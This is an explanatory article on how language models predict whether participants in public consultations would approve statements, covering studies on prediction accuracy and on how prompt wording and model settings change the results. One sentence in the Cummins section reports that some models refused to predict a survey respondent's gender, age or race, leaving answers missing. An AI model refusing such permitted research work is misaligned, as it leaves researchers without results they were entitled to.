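# How prompt and persona wording changes language-model predictions of participant approval

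## How a language model predicts whether a participant would approve a statement

An approval prediction is a language model's estimate of how a participant would rate or vote on a statement. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. The organizer of a public consultation, such as a city, company or research team, can write a prompt containing its records on a participant and a statement the participant never saw, then use the model's output in place of the participant's answer. The statements may concern abortion law, city improvements or AI norms, which are proposals about how AI systems should behave or be governed. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording can produce different estimates. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and in particular about whether it can change which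 statements appear to have majority support.

### Why a process needs predictions

The need for these predictions is easiest to see on Polis, an open-source platform that public bodies in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for consultations. Participants see short statements one at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can submit their own statements. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed the vote records of 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 128 statements. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably came back (Polis recognizes people by a browser cookie, so the real figure may be higher). In open-ended conversations, where new statements keep entering the pool, the median participant answered 15% of the available statements. Where the pool stayed small, the median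 participant answered 93%, though people cast only slightly more votes.

The table of participants against statements is mostly empty in the consultations that invite new ideas. Standard models of voting theory do not cover this case because they assume a complete ranking from every voter, as Flanigan and Volić (2026) note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. The missing information has to be estimated, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes estimating individual data points from estimating global measures. Approval predictions are estimates of individual data points, each being one person's view of one statement.

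Statistical methods for predicting participants' votes are older than language models. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the usual method, which uses existing votes to place participants and statements in a common space, then infers the missing votes from their positions. This method can't place a new statement that nobody has voted on yet.

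*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for open-ended decisions in which a language model writes new statements to serve as the options. Social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, normally assumes a fixed list of options. For a later version of the paper, the team ran a pilot in August 2024 in which 100 US residents described their views on abortion and the process condensed those views into five statements. Each of its five rounds produced new candidate statements, from nine in the first round to five in the last, and each candidate needed a rating from every participant not yet matched to a statement. The model supplied all of these ratings, about 2,300 in total, and the participants never saw the candidates. If people had given the ratings themselves, a participant still unmatched in the final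 round would have had to return five times and rate 35 statements.

### The two queries

Fish and colleagues build the process out of two kinds of request to the model. Write *i* for a participant, α for a statement, and u_i(α) for the participant's utility from the statement, which in the pilot is simply the rating that the participant would give it. The discriminative query is then

DISC(i, α) = u_i(α).

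An approval prediction is the answer a language model returns when a program prompts it for a particular person's rating of a particular statement.

The generative query, GEN(S, r), returns the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximizes the r-th highest rating within a group S. When r equals the size of the group, that rating is the lowest one, so the query returns the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. When r is 1, only the highest rating counts, so the statement needs to appeal to just one member.

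Both definitions describe an oracle, a source that is always right. Fish and colleagues first prove what a process could guarantee with such an oracle, then test how closely a model approximates it. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, extend the theory to allow for the model's errors. They call discriminative queries β-accurate if every prediction lies within β points of the participant's true rating. They also change the generative query to return the statement, within a word limit, that the most group members approve at a chosen level.

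In practice the generative query depends on the discriminative one, because no program can search every possible statement. In the pilot, the model wrote candidates for several clusters of like-minded participants, and the process kept the candidate with the best predicted ratings. The wording of the prediction prompt can therefore affect which statements the public sees, as well as how popular they look.

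### One prediction from start to finish

In the pilot, each participant answered four open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences, then rated five example statements and explained each rating. The prompt presents these as ten questions with the participant's own answers. An eleventh question gives the new statement and asks to what extent it captures the participant's full opinion, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The prompt begins with an instruction to act as a text-completion tool that saves the user time by guessing the next answer.

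The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then computes a probability for each token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rating is a single token, so these probabilities form a distribution over the seven ratings, and Fish and colleagues take its mean. Suppose the model puts probability 0.1 on a rating of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.4 on 5. The prediction is

0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3.

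They prefer the mean to the single most likely digit because it produces fewer ties between participants.

A rating is not yet an approval. For that the organizer needs a cut-off, and Boehmer and colleagues supply the definition: a participant approves a statement at level ℓ if u_i(α) ≥ ℓ. Put the predicted rating where the true one stands, count the participants who reach the level, divide by the size of the group, and the result is predicted support:

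predicted support = (number of participants in S with DISC(i, α) ≥ ℓ) / |S|.

If five participants have predicted ratings of 4.3, 2.1, 5.2, 3.9 and 4.0, a cut-off of 4 ("very well") counts three of them as approving, so predicted support is 60%. With a cut-off of 5 ("excellently"), the same predictions give 20%. Any claim that most people approve of something depends on a cut-off like this, but some processes don't need one. The pilot's process only sorts participants by predicted rating and assigns those with the highest ratings to the statement, so it would give the same result on any scale that kept the order.

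The same query can take different forms. Boehmer and colleagues wanted a process that needed no survey and could run on any text people had already written, such as a comment on Polis or a review of a drug. They had noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too highly, so their prompts ask for two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement and one for specificity, meaning how much of the detail in the person's text the statement reflects. The final prediction is the agreement score minus (6 − specificity)/5, so an agreement of 5 with a specificity of 3 gives 4.4. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses discriminative queries instead of ratings. These return a person's least favourite statement from a set, or the preferred one of two.

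### A participant's own words, or a persona

The participant description is everything a prompt tells the model about a participant. In the abortion pilot, it was long and personal. It included the 124 to 1,324 words that each participant wrote and their ratings of other statements, which showed how they used the scale.

Many studies use a persona, a much thinner description written as a character for the model to play, often from demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), for example, predicts Czech voting behaviour from sociodemographic profiles. Its explanation of how this can work is that the model has compressed a great deal of training text linking traits such as age and education to party choice. A set of simulated respondents made by prompting a model with many personas is called a silicon sample.

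When the prompt gives a persona, the model predicts from what it has learned about people of that type, so two participants with the same profile get the same prediction under the same settings, however much they disagree. When the prompt gives the participant's own words, it may already contain the opinion, and the model's task is closer to working out what follows from it. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) made a similar comparison in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They trained models further to predict individuals' choices among policies of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro, and compared them with a rule that uses only a participant's self-reported political orientation.

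Predicting from a persona overlaps with predicting from a participant's own words, because people mention their age, religion or job when they explain their views, and a model may rely on those clues. But much of the evidence on wording comes from personas, and it may not apply when the model is given the participant's own words. Rewording one line changes a quarter of a four-line profile, but a much smaller share of a prompt that includes a thousand words from the participant. Whether it also changes the prediction less has to be tested.

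### Four places where the organizer chooses

The organizer (the person or body running the process) chooses words or settings in four places, marked with letters in the invented example prompt below.

> **(A)** Below are one resident's answers to a survey about chatbots. Predict how this resident would answer the final question.
>
> **(B)** The resident wrote: "I use a chatbot for work emails. Last year it gave me a wrong filing deadline and sounded completely certain about it."
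> The resident earlier rated "Chatbots should refuse all medical questions" 1 and "Companies should publish the mistakes their chatbots make" 5.
>
> **(C)** Final question: how well does this statement capture the resident's view? "A chatbot should tell the user when it is unsure of an answer." Reply with one number from 0 (very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally).
>
> **(D)** *The settings outside the text are the model, its version, a temperature of 0, and one reply.*

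A persona version would replace everything under (B) with something like "You are a 46-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree who votes Democratic."

(A) is the instruction. The pilot's instruction describes a survey that the user is partway through, while Boehmer and colleagues tell the model to determine how much a user would agree with a statement and don't mention a survey.

For the participant description (B), the organizer decides which answers to include, in what order, and whether to quote or summarize them. Fish and colleagues quote participants verbatim in their prediction prompt, but they use model-written summaries in their generative query, partly to reduce the influence of a participant's writing style on the result.

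The statement and its answer options are at (C). The pilot's scale is deliberately lopsided. Its midpoint is "well", with three stronger levels above it, because Fish and colleagues wanted to separate people who broadly agree with a statement from people whose view it captures in detail. On the agreement scale of Boehmer and colleagues, a 3 means that the user agrees with about half of the statement's points. The questions behind the two scales differ in meaning, because a person can agree with every word of a statement that misses most of what they think. An honest human respondent might therefore also answer them differently.

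(D) covers the model and its sampling settings. The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At a temperature above zero, an organizer who takes a single reply may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next from the same prompt. Reading off the probabilities, as in the 4.3 example, gives the whole distribution from one call.

A configuration is one full set of these choices. The organizer also chooses the cut-off, but this step comes after the model has answered. Boehmer and colleagues used one configuration for all four test cases, without tuning the prompts to each dataset. They list as a limitation of GPT-4o that individual responses can be "very prompt-dependent".

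A system now open to the public divides these choices among more parties. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform of the same name where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of the answers. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements, some of which other agents have written. A voting rule called the Schulze method then selects the winning statement from the rankings. At the time of the report, in May 2026, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

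Each of those rankings is a set of approval predictions in another form, since it orders the candidates as the agent predicts its user would, without any rating or cut-off. When a new candidate arrives, the platform inserts it at the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next revise theirs, so part of a ranking may be a placeholder that reflects no prediction. Users can inspect and edit what their agent produces. They can also bring their own agent, built on separate software called OpenClaw. That agent may run on a different model with a different prompt, so two people with identical views can enter the same deliberation under two configurations, only one of which the platform's operators chose.

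## The case that predicted approval is reliable enough to use

Researchers who propose using approval predictions argue that an organizer can design a process whose results stay acceptable as long as a language model's predictions are close enough to the truth, even if some are wrong, and can then measure how close they are. On this view, a change of wording is another source of error and should be judged by its size, like any other.

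### Proofs first, measurements second

Fish and colleagues separate their proofs about perfect queries from their tests of a real model because social choice theory relies on proofs, and it is hard to prove anything about a language model's output. They call the proofs "future-proof" because a better model brings the process closer to the ideal without any change to the mathematics.

Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose a process sums up the views of 100 people in five statements and assigns 20 people to each. The guarantee fails if at least 20 people would all rate the same other statement at some level θ or above, but all rate their assigned statements below θ. The other statement can be any possible text, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which candidate statements someone wrote down.

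A short process meets this standard when the queries are perfect. It uses the generative query to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest. Suppose this left a neglected group, and consider the first member to receive a statement. The whole group was still in the pool then, so there was a statement that at least 20 people would rate at θ or above, and the query must have returned one at least that good. All 20 people who received it, including this member, therefore rate it at θ or above, so the group was not neglected.

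The last step assumes that the process picked the right 20 people. If the predictions are wrong, it may give the statement to people who dislike it.

### How much error the guarantee survives

Boehmer and colleagues worked out how the guarantee weakens when the predictions are only β-accurate, that is, within β points of the true ratings. They also allow for errors in the generative query. δ measures the query's error, in rating points, in estimating how much people like the statement it returns. The fractions γ and μ describe how far the query falls short in finding supporters and in using the word limit, respectively, and both equal 1 when there is no shortfall.

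Their main theorem weakens the guarantee in two ways. A neglected group now has to be larger than before, by a factor of 1/(γμ), before the theorem excludes it. Its members also have to be worse off. They must all rate some other statement at θ or above while rating their assigned statements below

θ − (2β + δ).

The prediction error β counts twice. For example, suppose β is 1, there are no other errors, and 20 people would all rate some statement 6 out of 6. This version of the process first looks for statements that enough people approve at level 6, then lowers the level step by step. If the model predicts only 5 for all 20 people, the process may not find enough support until it reaches level 5. At that level, it also counts people as approving a statement when their true rating is 4 but the model predicts 5. A member of the group can then end up with a statement they rate 4, two points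 below the 6 they could have had. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other process can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ from queries with these errors.

On a scale from 1 to 6, two ratings can differ by at most 5 points, so the guarantee rules nothing out once β reaches 2.5, even with a perfect generative query. β is a worst-case error, so a single prediction that misses by 3 points makes it at least 3, however accurate the others are. Tests of real models usually report an average error, which an organizer can't substitute for β.

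The theorem covers prediction errors from any source, including prompt wording. If two prompts are both β-accurate, the guarantee holds for both, and their predictions for the same person and statement differ by at most 2β. Comparing predictions can therefore reveal errors without human answers. If one prompt predicts a 5 and a reworded version predicts a 2, at least one of them is wrong by 1.5 points or more. But two prompts that satisfy the same guarantee can still produce different lists of statements.

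β-accuracy only loosely limits predicted support. Because each prediction is within β of the true rating, predicted support at a cut-off of ℓ lies between the share of people whose true rating is at least ℓ + β and the share whose true rating is at least ℓ − β. Suppose 30% of participants would rate an AI norm 5 or 6, 25% would rate it 4, 20% would rate it 3, and the rest would rate it lower. With a cut-off of 4, true support is 55%, but with β = 1, predicted support could be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

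Those are extremes, and errors rarely all point the worst way. Boehmer and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 60 artificial participants who held opinions on five issues, adding random errors to the true answers. Without errors, the version of the process that the theorem covers left no neglected group in any of 100 runs. With β = 1 and moderate errors in the generative query, 45 runs had a neglected group by the original, strict definition, though average utility fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. With β = 2 and larger generative errors, all 100 runs had one. The losses were still well short of what the theorem permits. (A point was also a smaller step here than on a six-point scale, because utilities could range from −7.5 to 12.5.)

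The simulation drew each prediction's error separately, so many of the errors would have cancelled out. A change of wording might instead push many predictions in the same direction, and the simulation doesn't cover that case.

The theorem does not cover PROSE, the program that Boehmer and colleagues built. The theorem requires the process to try every statement length up to the word budget, but PROSE saves money by trying only some of them, such as 17 of a possible 160 for the drug reviews. The case for PROSE therefore depends on how it performs.

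### How closely the predictions match people's answers

Fish and colleagues tested their predictions on the five example statements that every participant in the abortion pilot had rated. They removed one rated statement from the prompt, had GPT-4o predict the missing rating, and repeated this for all five statements and all 100 participants. Across the 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

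The pilot's process uses only the order of the predictions, so they also compared predictions two at a time, leaving out pairs with equal true ratings. The model put 86.7% of these pairs in the right order, while guessing would give 50%. Mistakes were rare when the true ratings differed by more than one step.

A model could do well on this test just by predicting which statements are popular or which participants give high ratings to everything. Fish and colleagues checked for this by restricting the pairs. The model still ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly when both ratings were of the same statement, so that popularity couldn't help, and 87.4% when both came from the same participant. This is good evidence that the predictions reflect what a particular person thinks of a particular statement.

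However, GPT-4o wrote the five example statements before seeing any responses, and each took a distinct position. The statements that the process later generated were compromises written for groups of similar participants, and it is probably harder to tell apart two people's reactions to a compromise. Ordering pairs correctly also doesn't show that the predicted ratings are at the right level. If a new wording added half a point to every prediction, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the pilot's assignments would stay the same, but predicted support at a fixed cut-off could change a lot. The evidence on level is the average error of 0.93 points and a comparison of average predictions with true ratings. Fish and colleagues describe the predictions as roughly calibrated.

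In their second test, Fish and colleagues had a new sample of 100 US residents rate the five final statements. They then assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally", 30 said "excellently", and only one chose a level below "well".

The 84% is a measure of the statements and only indirect evidence that the predictions are reliable. The matching used the new participants' own ratings, so the model didn't have to predict anything about them. The predictions only helped to choose the statements, and a much simpler method did nearly as well. Fish and colleagues also gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked for five representative statements in a single request, with no individual predictions. With that list, 78 of the same 100 people felt represented "excellently"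 or "exceptionally", and three felt less than "well" represented. The full process did better on proportionality. The researchers looked for groups neglected by each list, using the other list's statements as alternatives. The largest group they found had five members for the full process's list and nine for the simpler one, both well below the 20 that would break the guarantee.

Some other figures in the paper look like human judgements but are predictions. One is the finding that participants prefer a generated statement to one by a random fellow participant 74.5% of the time. Participants never saw the generated statements, and the preference comes from comparing predicted ratings. This figure will be too high if the model tends to overrate statements in its own style.

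An earlier pilot by the same team dealt with an AI norm for chatbot personalization, or how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. Boehmer and colleagues say the pilot had hundreds of participants and that its five final statements faithfully represent the views of the US population. Two of the three, Fish and Procaccia, had worked on the pilot. Like the 84%, this claim is about the final statements. It shows that people have used the method on AI norms, but it doesn't separately measure how accurate the predictions are on that subject.

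*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions made from spoken interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about 45 minutes about their life, their work and their views on three workplace topics. GPT-4.1 then received the transcript and one policy proposal, with a prompt asking for a short explanation followed by predicted agreement from 0 to 100. The proposals were a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. About 90 interviewees also voted on the proposals on a six-point scale.

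Fulay and colleagues counted a prediction as correct when it fell on the same side of the middle as the person's vote. Accuracy was 81% for two of the proposals and 84% for the third, an average of 82%. Accuracy alone can mislead, because if 80% of participants opposed a proposal, a program that predicted opposition for everybody would be 80% accurate. But the correlation between predictions and votes ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, which is high enough to show that the predictions did distinguish between people.

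However, the test was fairly easy because the model could often find the answer in the interview transcript. For example, one interview question asked how participants felt about companies prioritizing local over foreign applicants, and one of the proposals said that companies should do this. A process that writes new statements needs predictions about claims that nobody has raised with the participant.

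Fulay and colleagues also report an average error of 17 points out of 100, but they first used regression to convert the votes to the scale of the predictions. That conversion would have hidden the error if the model had overestimated everyone's support by ten points. The 82% accuracy also doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates overall support. With 18 wrong predictions among 100 participants, predicted support would be exactly right if the model misclassified nine supporters and nine opponents, but 18 points too low if it misclassified 18 supporters.

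People who explored a display of these predictions, along with clips from other participants' interviews, reported more trust in the decision than people who didn't. This higher trust isn't evidence that the predictions were accurate. Fulay and colleagues had selected the displayed profiles so that average predicted support always went against the viewer's own position.

### Do individual errors cancel out?

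Defenders of approval predictions can accept a fair number of individual mistakes if the totals are accurate. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* provides some early evidence for this, though it used much weaker models and only demographic descriptions of people. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo took 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, made by 267 participants on a Brazilian website during the 2022 election. They trained six language models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The best, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule based on political orientation, which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's policies and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's.

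To measure totals, they gave each policy a win rate, the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. Write w_ij for the number of times that participants chose policy i over policy j. The win rate of policy i is

W_i = Σ_j w_ij / Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji).

They then estimated the win rates from a small random sample and compared them with those of all 267 participants. A 5% sample, or about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for another fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions still added 7 to 10 percentage points.

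These gains didn't depend much on which demographic details the prompt included, or on whether it was in English or Portuguese, which is encouraging for an organizer who cares about totals. But the same paper, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, also reports that all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than other people. Errors concentrated in one group may not cancel out. Reversing the order of the two policies could also change a model's answer, and in some cases the answers agreed less than 70% of the time. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo acknowledge that they didn't try many versions of the prompt.

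### Two prompts for the same task

Few of these tests vary the wording. Fish and colleagues tested one prediction prompt on GPT-4o, and Fulay and colleagues tested one on GPT-4.1. Each accuracy figure comes from one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show whether another sensible prompt would have been more accurate, less accurate, or equally accurate but wrong about different people. The proofs still apply to a new prompt or model, but researchers have to repeat the measurements.

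Boehmer and colleagues compared two prompts because they had no human ratings of the statements PROSE produced. They needed a second predictor to grade the statements, since reusing PROSE's own prompts would have favoured PROSE. PROSE gets its agreement and specificity scores by prompting for bare numbers. Under the grading prompt, GPT-4o must summarize the user's views and note what the statement leaves out and what it contradicts before choosing a score from 1 to 6. PROSE received higher grades than four simpler methods on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

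They then checked both predictors against real votes from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Of its 2,031 users, 51 had upvoted at least five comments by other people and downvoted at least five. Boehmer and colleagues drew five of each at random for every user and asked whether the average prediction was higher for the upvoted comments. It was for 84% of the users, or 43 of 51, with a confidence interval from 72.5% to 92.1%. Both predictors scored 84%, but the 43 users weren't all the same people:

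| | Grading prompt right | Grading prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **PROSE's prompts right** | 39 users | 4 users |
| **PROSE's prompts wrong** | 4 users | 4 users |

For 8 of the 51 users (16%), one predictor scored the user's upvoted comments higher and the other scored the downvoted ones higher. Each was right for four of the eight. An organizer who had tested only one predictor would have seen its 84% accuracy but not this disagreement. The predictors agreed even less on the size of the gap between a user's upvoted and downvoted comments, with a correlation of only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the grader is independent of PROSE. It also means that an organizer choosing between two equally accurate prompts can get different predictions about the same person depending on the choice.

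The two predictors' mistakes overlap more than chance would produce. If they had failed independently, both would have been wrong about only one or two users, and they would have disagreed about 13 or 14. Some people seem hard to predict from what they have written, whatever the prompt.

The 16% is the rate of disagreement between two predictors that Boehmer and colleagues designed to be different, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording a prompt. Only one of them reasons before answering, and their questions differ, since the grading prompt is about how fully a statement summarizes the user's opinion. A light paraphrase would probably cause less disagreement. The sample is also small. The predictors agreed in 43 of 51 cases, which gives a confidence interval of about 8% to 28% for the rate of disagreement.

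Averaging over five upvoted and five downvoted comments hides errors on single comments. If errors were independent and normally distributed and all users were equally predictable, a model that ranked one upvoted comment above one downvoted comment 67% of the time would rank the averages correctly 84% of the time. Predictions for single comments may therefore be much less accurate than 84%, and two prompts may disagree about them more than 16% of the time.

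The comparison also doesn't measure predicted support. Boehmer and colleagues grouped the predictions by user, to see whether each person's upvoted comments scored higher. Predicted support groups them by statement and counts how many people reach the cut-off. Switching from one predictor to the other improved the predictions for four users and worsened them for four. This might leave the support for every comment in Bowling Green almost unchanged, or it might move several comments across the 50% line. Finding out would require running both prompts on the same statements for all the participants and comparing the totals.

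## The case that the choice of settings decides the result

Critics of approval predictions point to disagreements like the one between these two equally accurate prompts. An organizer has to pick one of many reasonable configurations. If they give different results and the organizer can't tell which is right, the choice of settings may decide what the public appears to want. An organizer with a favourite outcome could search for settings that produce it. An honest organizer could do the same unintentionally by adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible, since that judgment depends on what the organizer expected.

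Psychologists have had this problem in their own experiments. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that researchers can get false positives unexpectedly often when they choose freely how to analyse their data and don't disclose those choices. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that this can happen even when researchers aren't searching for a particular result, and called it the garden of forking paths. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, argues that silicon samples are at least as vulnerable, because a prompt can vary in almost endless ways.

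Approval predictions also can't be checked directly, because the participant hasn't voted on the statement. Researchers can use real votes on other statements to rule out bad configurations, but not to decide between two that predict those votes equally well and disagree about the new statement.

### One group of people, 252 configurations

Cummins took 85 people from a large psychology dataset who had completed two questionnaires. The first measures belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, and has six items with a total score from 6 to 36. In the second, people rate their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. Cummins then had language models answer both questionnaires on behalf of each person.

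Cummins varied only four choices: the model, its reasoning effort or temperature, the demographic details in the prompt, and how the prompt presented the items. There were nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. Four were OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Cummins ran these at low and high effort. The other five ran at four temperatures, which makes 4 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 28 combinations of model and setting. The prompt gave either no demographic details, only age and gender, or a fuller profile that included education, income and political identity. It presented the items all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one. This gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, and most researchers would accept any of them.

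Cummins first checked whether each configuration put the 85 people in roughly the right order. The rank correlation with their real scores (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) ran from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings. Fuller profiles generally helped, but no configuration did well. Fulay and colleagues got much higher correlations using long interviews, so much of this weakness may be due to how little information a demographic profile contains.

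A second test compared the distributions of simulated and real scores. It used Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, here given as a fraction of the scale's length. For belief in a just world, the average configuration was off by 0.19, or nearly 6 points on the 30-point range, while two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.05. For gut feelings, the figures were 0.07 and 0.03.

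Results varied most in the third test, which measured how strongly the two questionnaires were related. The correlation was 0.26 among the real participants, but it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the configuration. A researcher could therefore have reported a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one from the same 85 people.

The configuration closest to the human figure used GPT-3.5 Turbo with the fuller profile, one item at a time and a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

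| Temperature | Simulated correlation (human figure: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The numbers don't rise or fall steadily with temperature, so a researcher couldn't have worked out the best setting from the results at two others.

Doing well on one test also didn't mean that a configuration would do well on another. Configurations that matched the distribution of one questionnaire were not significantly more likely to match the distribution of the other. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to make larger errors on the relationship between the two questionnaires (r = 0.24 between ranking accuracy and size of error). An organizer who has checked only that a configuration ranks people well therefore can't rely on it to predict support, although that check was enough for the abortion pilot.

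### How much of the spread is chance

With only 85 people, much of the variation could be noise. The human correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. To check this, Cummins split the real participants into random halves 1,000 times and compared the correlations in the two halves. The median gap between two human halves was 0.24. The median gap between a simulation and a human half was 0.26, so a typical configuration estimated the relationship almost as well as 40-odd real people did.

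The comparison doesn't help approval predictions much, though, because it covers only the relationship between the questionnaires. The distribution of scores is closer to what predicting support requires, and there the human halves matched each other far better than the average configuration matched the human data. The configuration that beat the human halves most often, in 89% of the splits where Cummins could compare them, gave the model the same prompt for all 85 people, with no information about any of them. A silicon sample like that can come close to a correlation in a population and still be useless for predicting what any particular person would approve.

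The temperature results are also less dramatic than they look. A correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so two independent correlations can easily differ by 0.2 by chance. Cummins also chose this configuration because it was the most accurate of more than 200, so some of its accuracy was probably luck, which would make similar configurations look worse by comparison. Chance alone could explain the drop from 0.24 to 0.00, but the drop to −0.18 is hard to explain that way. Running each configuration several times would have separated the effect of temperature from ordinary variation between runs.

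Cummins did a rougher check, looking only at the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0, where repeated runs should barely differ. Their correlations also ran from −0.40 to 0.78, so the full spread appeared where sampling randomness was lowest. That is the best evidence in the study that the settings themselves matter. It doesn't remove every weakness of a small sample, because at temperature 0 a model may give many people the same answer and leave the correlation to depend on a few who differ. (Some configurations gave everyone the same score, and Cummins had to leave them out of this test.)

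The simulated correlation averaged 0.21 across all the configurations, close to the human figure, so some of the errors cancelled out. Someone who runs a single configuration does not benefit from this averaging.

### A published result under 66 configurations

Cummins's second study tested whether the same flexibility could affect a result that other researchers already rely on. The result came from the third study in *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), a paper that helped establish the use of silicon samples and has more than 1,300 citations. Argyle and colleagues wrote each respondent's answers to a large 2016 US election survey as an interview, left one answer out, and had GPT-3 fill it in. The questions included age, church attendance, party identification and vote choice.

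They wanted to know whether the simulated answers were related to one another in the way that real answers are. They calculated Cramér's V for every pair of questions in both the simulation and the survey, then compared the two sets of values. Cramér's V runs from 0, when two answers are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other. Cummins recalculated the agreement between the two sets as r = 0.72, with an average difference of 0.05.

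Cummins reran the task with 500 of the original respondents, four newer models, different temperatures or levels of effort, and three prompt formats: the original interview, a narrative profile and a bulleted list. The model received either all the respondent's other answers or a shorter set that left out most of the political ones. Of the 66 configurations, 53 gave enough answers to analyse. Agreement with the human pattern ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Someone who tried only one configuration could have concluded that silicon samples work well or that they hardly work, depending on which one they chose.

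The highest agreement, 0.84, came from a configuration with complete answers for fewer than 100 respondents. Among configurations with at least 100, the maximum was 0.78 and the minimum was still 0.23. Many answers were missing because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Dropping those three questions let Cummins analyse all 66 configurations, and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

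The measure of success matters here too. Every new configuration was further from the human values than GPT-3 had been, with average differences from 0.08 to 0.19, even though several matched the overall pattern better. (Smaller samples tend to inflate Cramér's V, which may explain part of this.)

Giving the model more information about the respondent did not reliably improve the result. The ten best configurations were split evenly between the full set of answers and the shorter set. Performance on another task was also a poor guide to which settings would work. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full information, but similar settings had done worse than about three-quarters of configurations at recovering the relationship in the first study.

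Cummins tested whether an organizer could use some real answers to find a good configuration, by choosing the best one on half of the people and applying it to the other half. This failed with the 85 participants. The chosen configuration was almost exactly right on the first half, but on the second half it gave a correlation of −0.02 when the human figure was 0.36. It worked with the 500 survey respondents, where agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. An organizer with enough human answers to the same questions can therefore choose good settings, contrary to the claim that nothing can guide the choice.

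In both studies, Cummins measured fidelity to survey data, not approval of statements. The models answered fixed survey items, mostly from demographic details and never from anything the person had written. Few of the changes to the settings were rewordings. The first study varied the model, the temperature, the profile and the grouping of the questions. The second used three prompt styles, but these differed much more than two paraphrases would. Cummins shows that configurations as a whole can change a conclusion, but not how much of that effect comes from wording alone.

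### Pew's simulated panel

Many of the limits of Cummins's work come from small samples and thin profiles, which a much larger experiment avoided. On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which compares simulated answers with three surveys Pew ran with US adults earlier that year. Pew made a "digital twin" of each respondent, a simulated person with the same characteristics, and had it take the same survey.

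According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each twin's prompt contained a long demographic profile, including the respondent's past votes, and 71 further variables from a survey the respondent had taken in 2025, one of which was whether more AI in daily life is good or bad for society. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 write a short commentary on each respondent from a social scientist's point of view, to draw out what the raw answers might imply. The twin then answered the questions one at a time, in the order the respondent had seen them, with its own earlier answers added to the prompt.

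Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results from Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average. On about 28% of questions, the average difference was more than 15 points. For example, 3% of adults in the simulation had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% in the human results.

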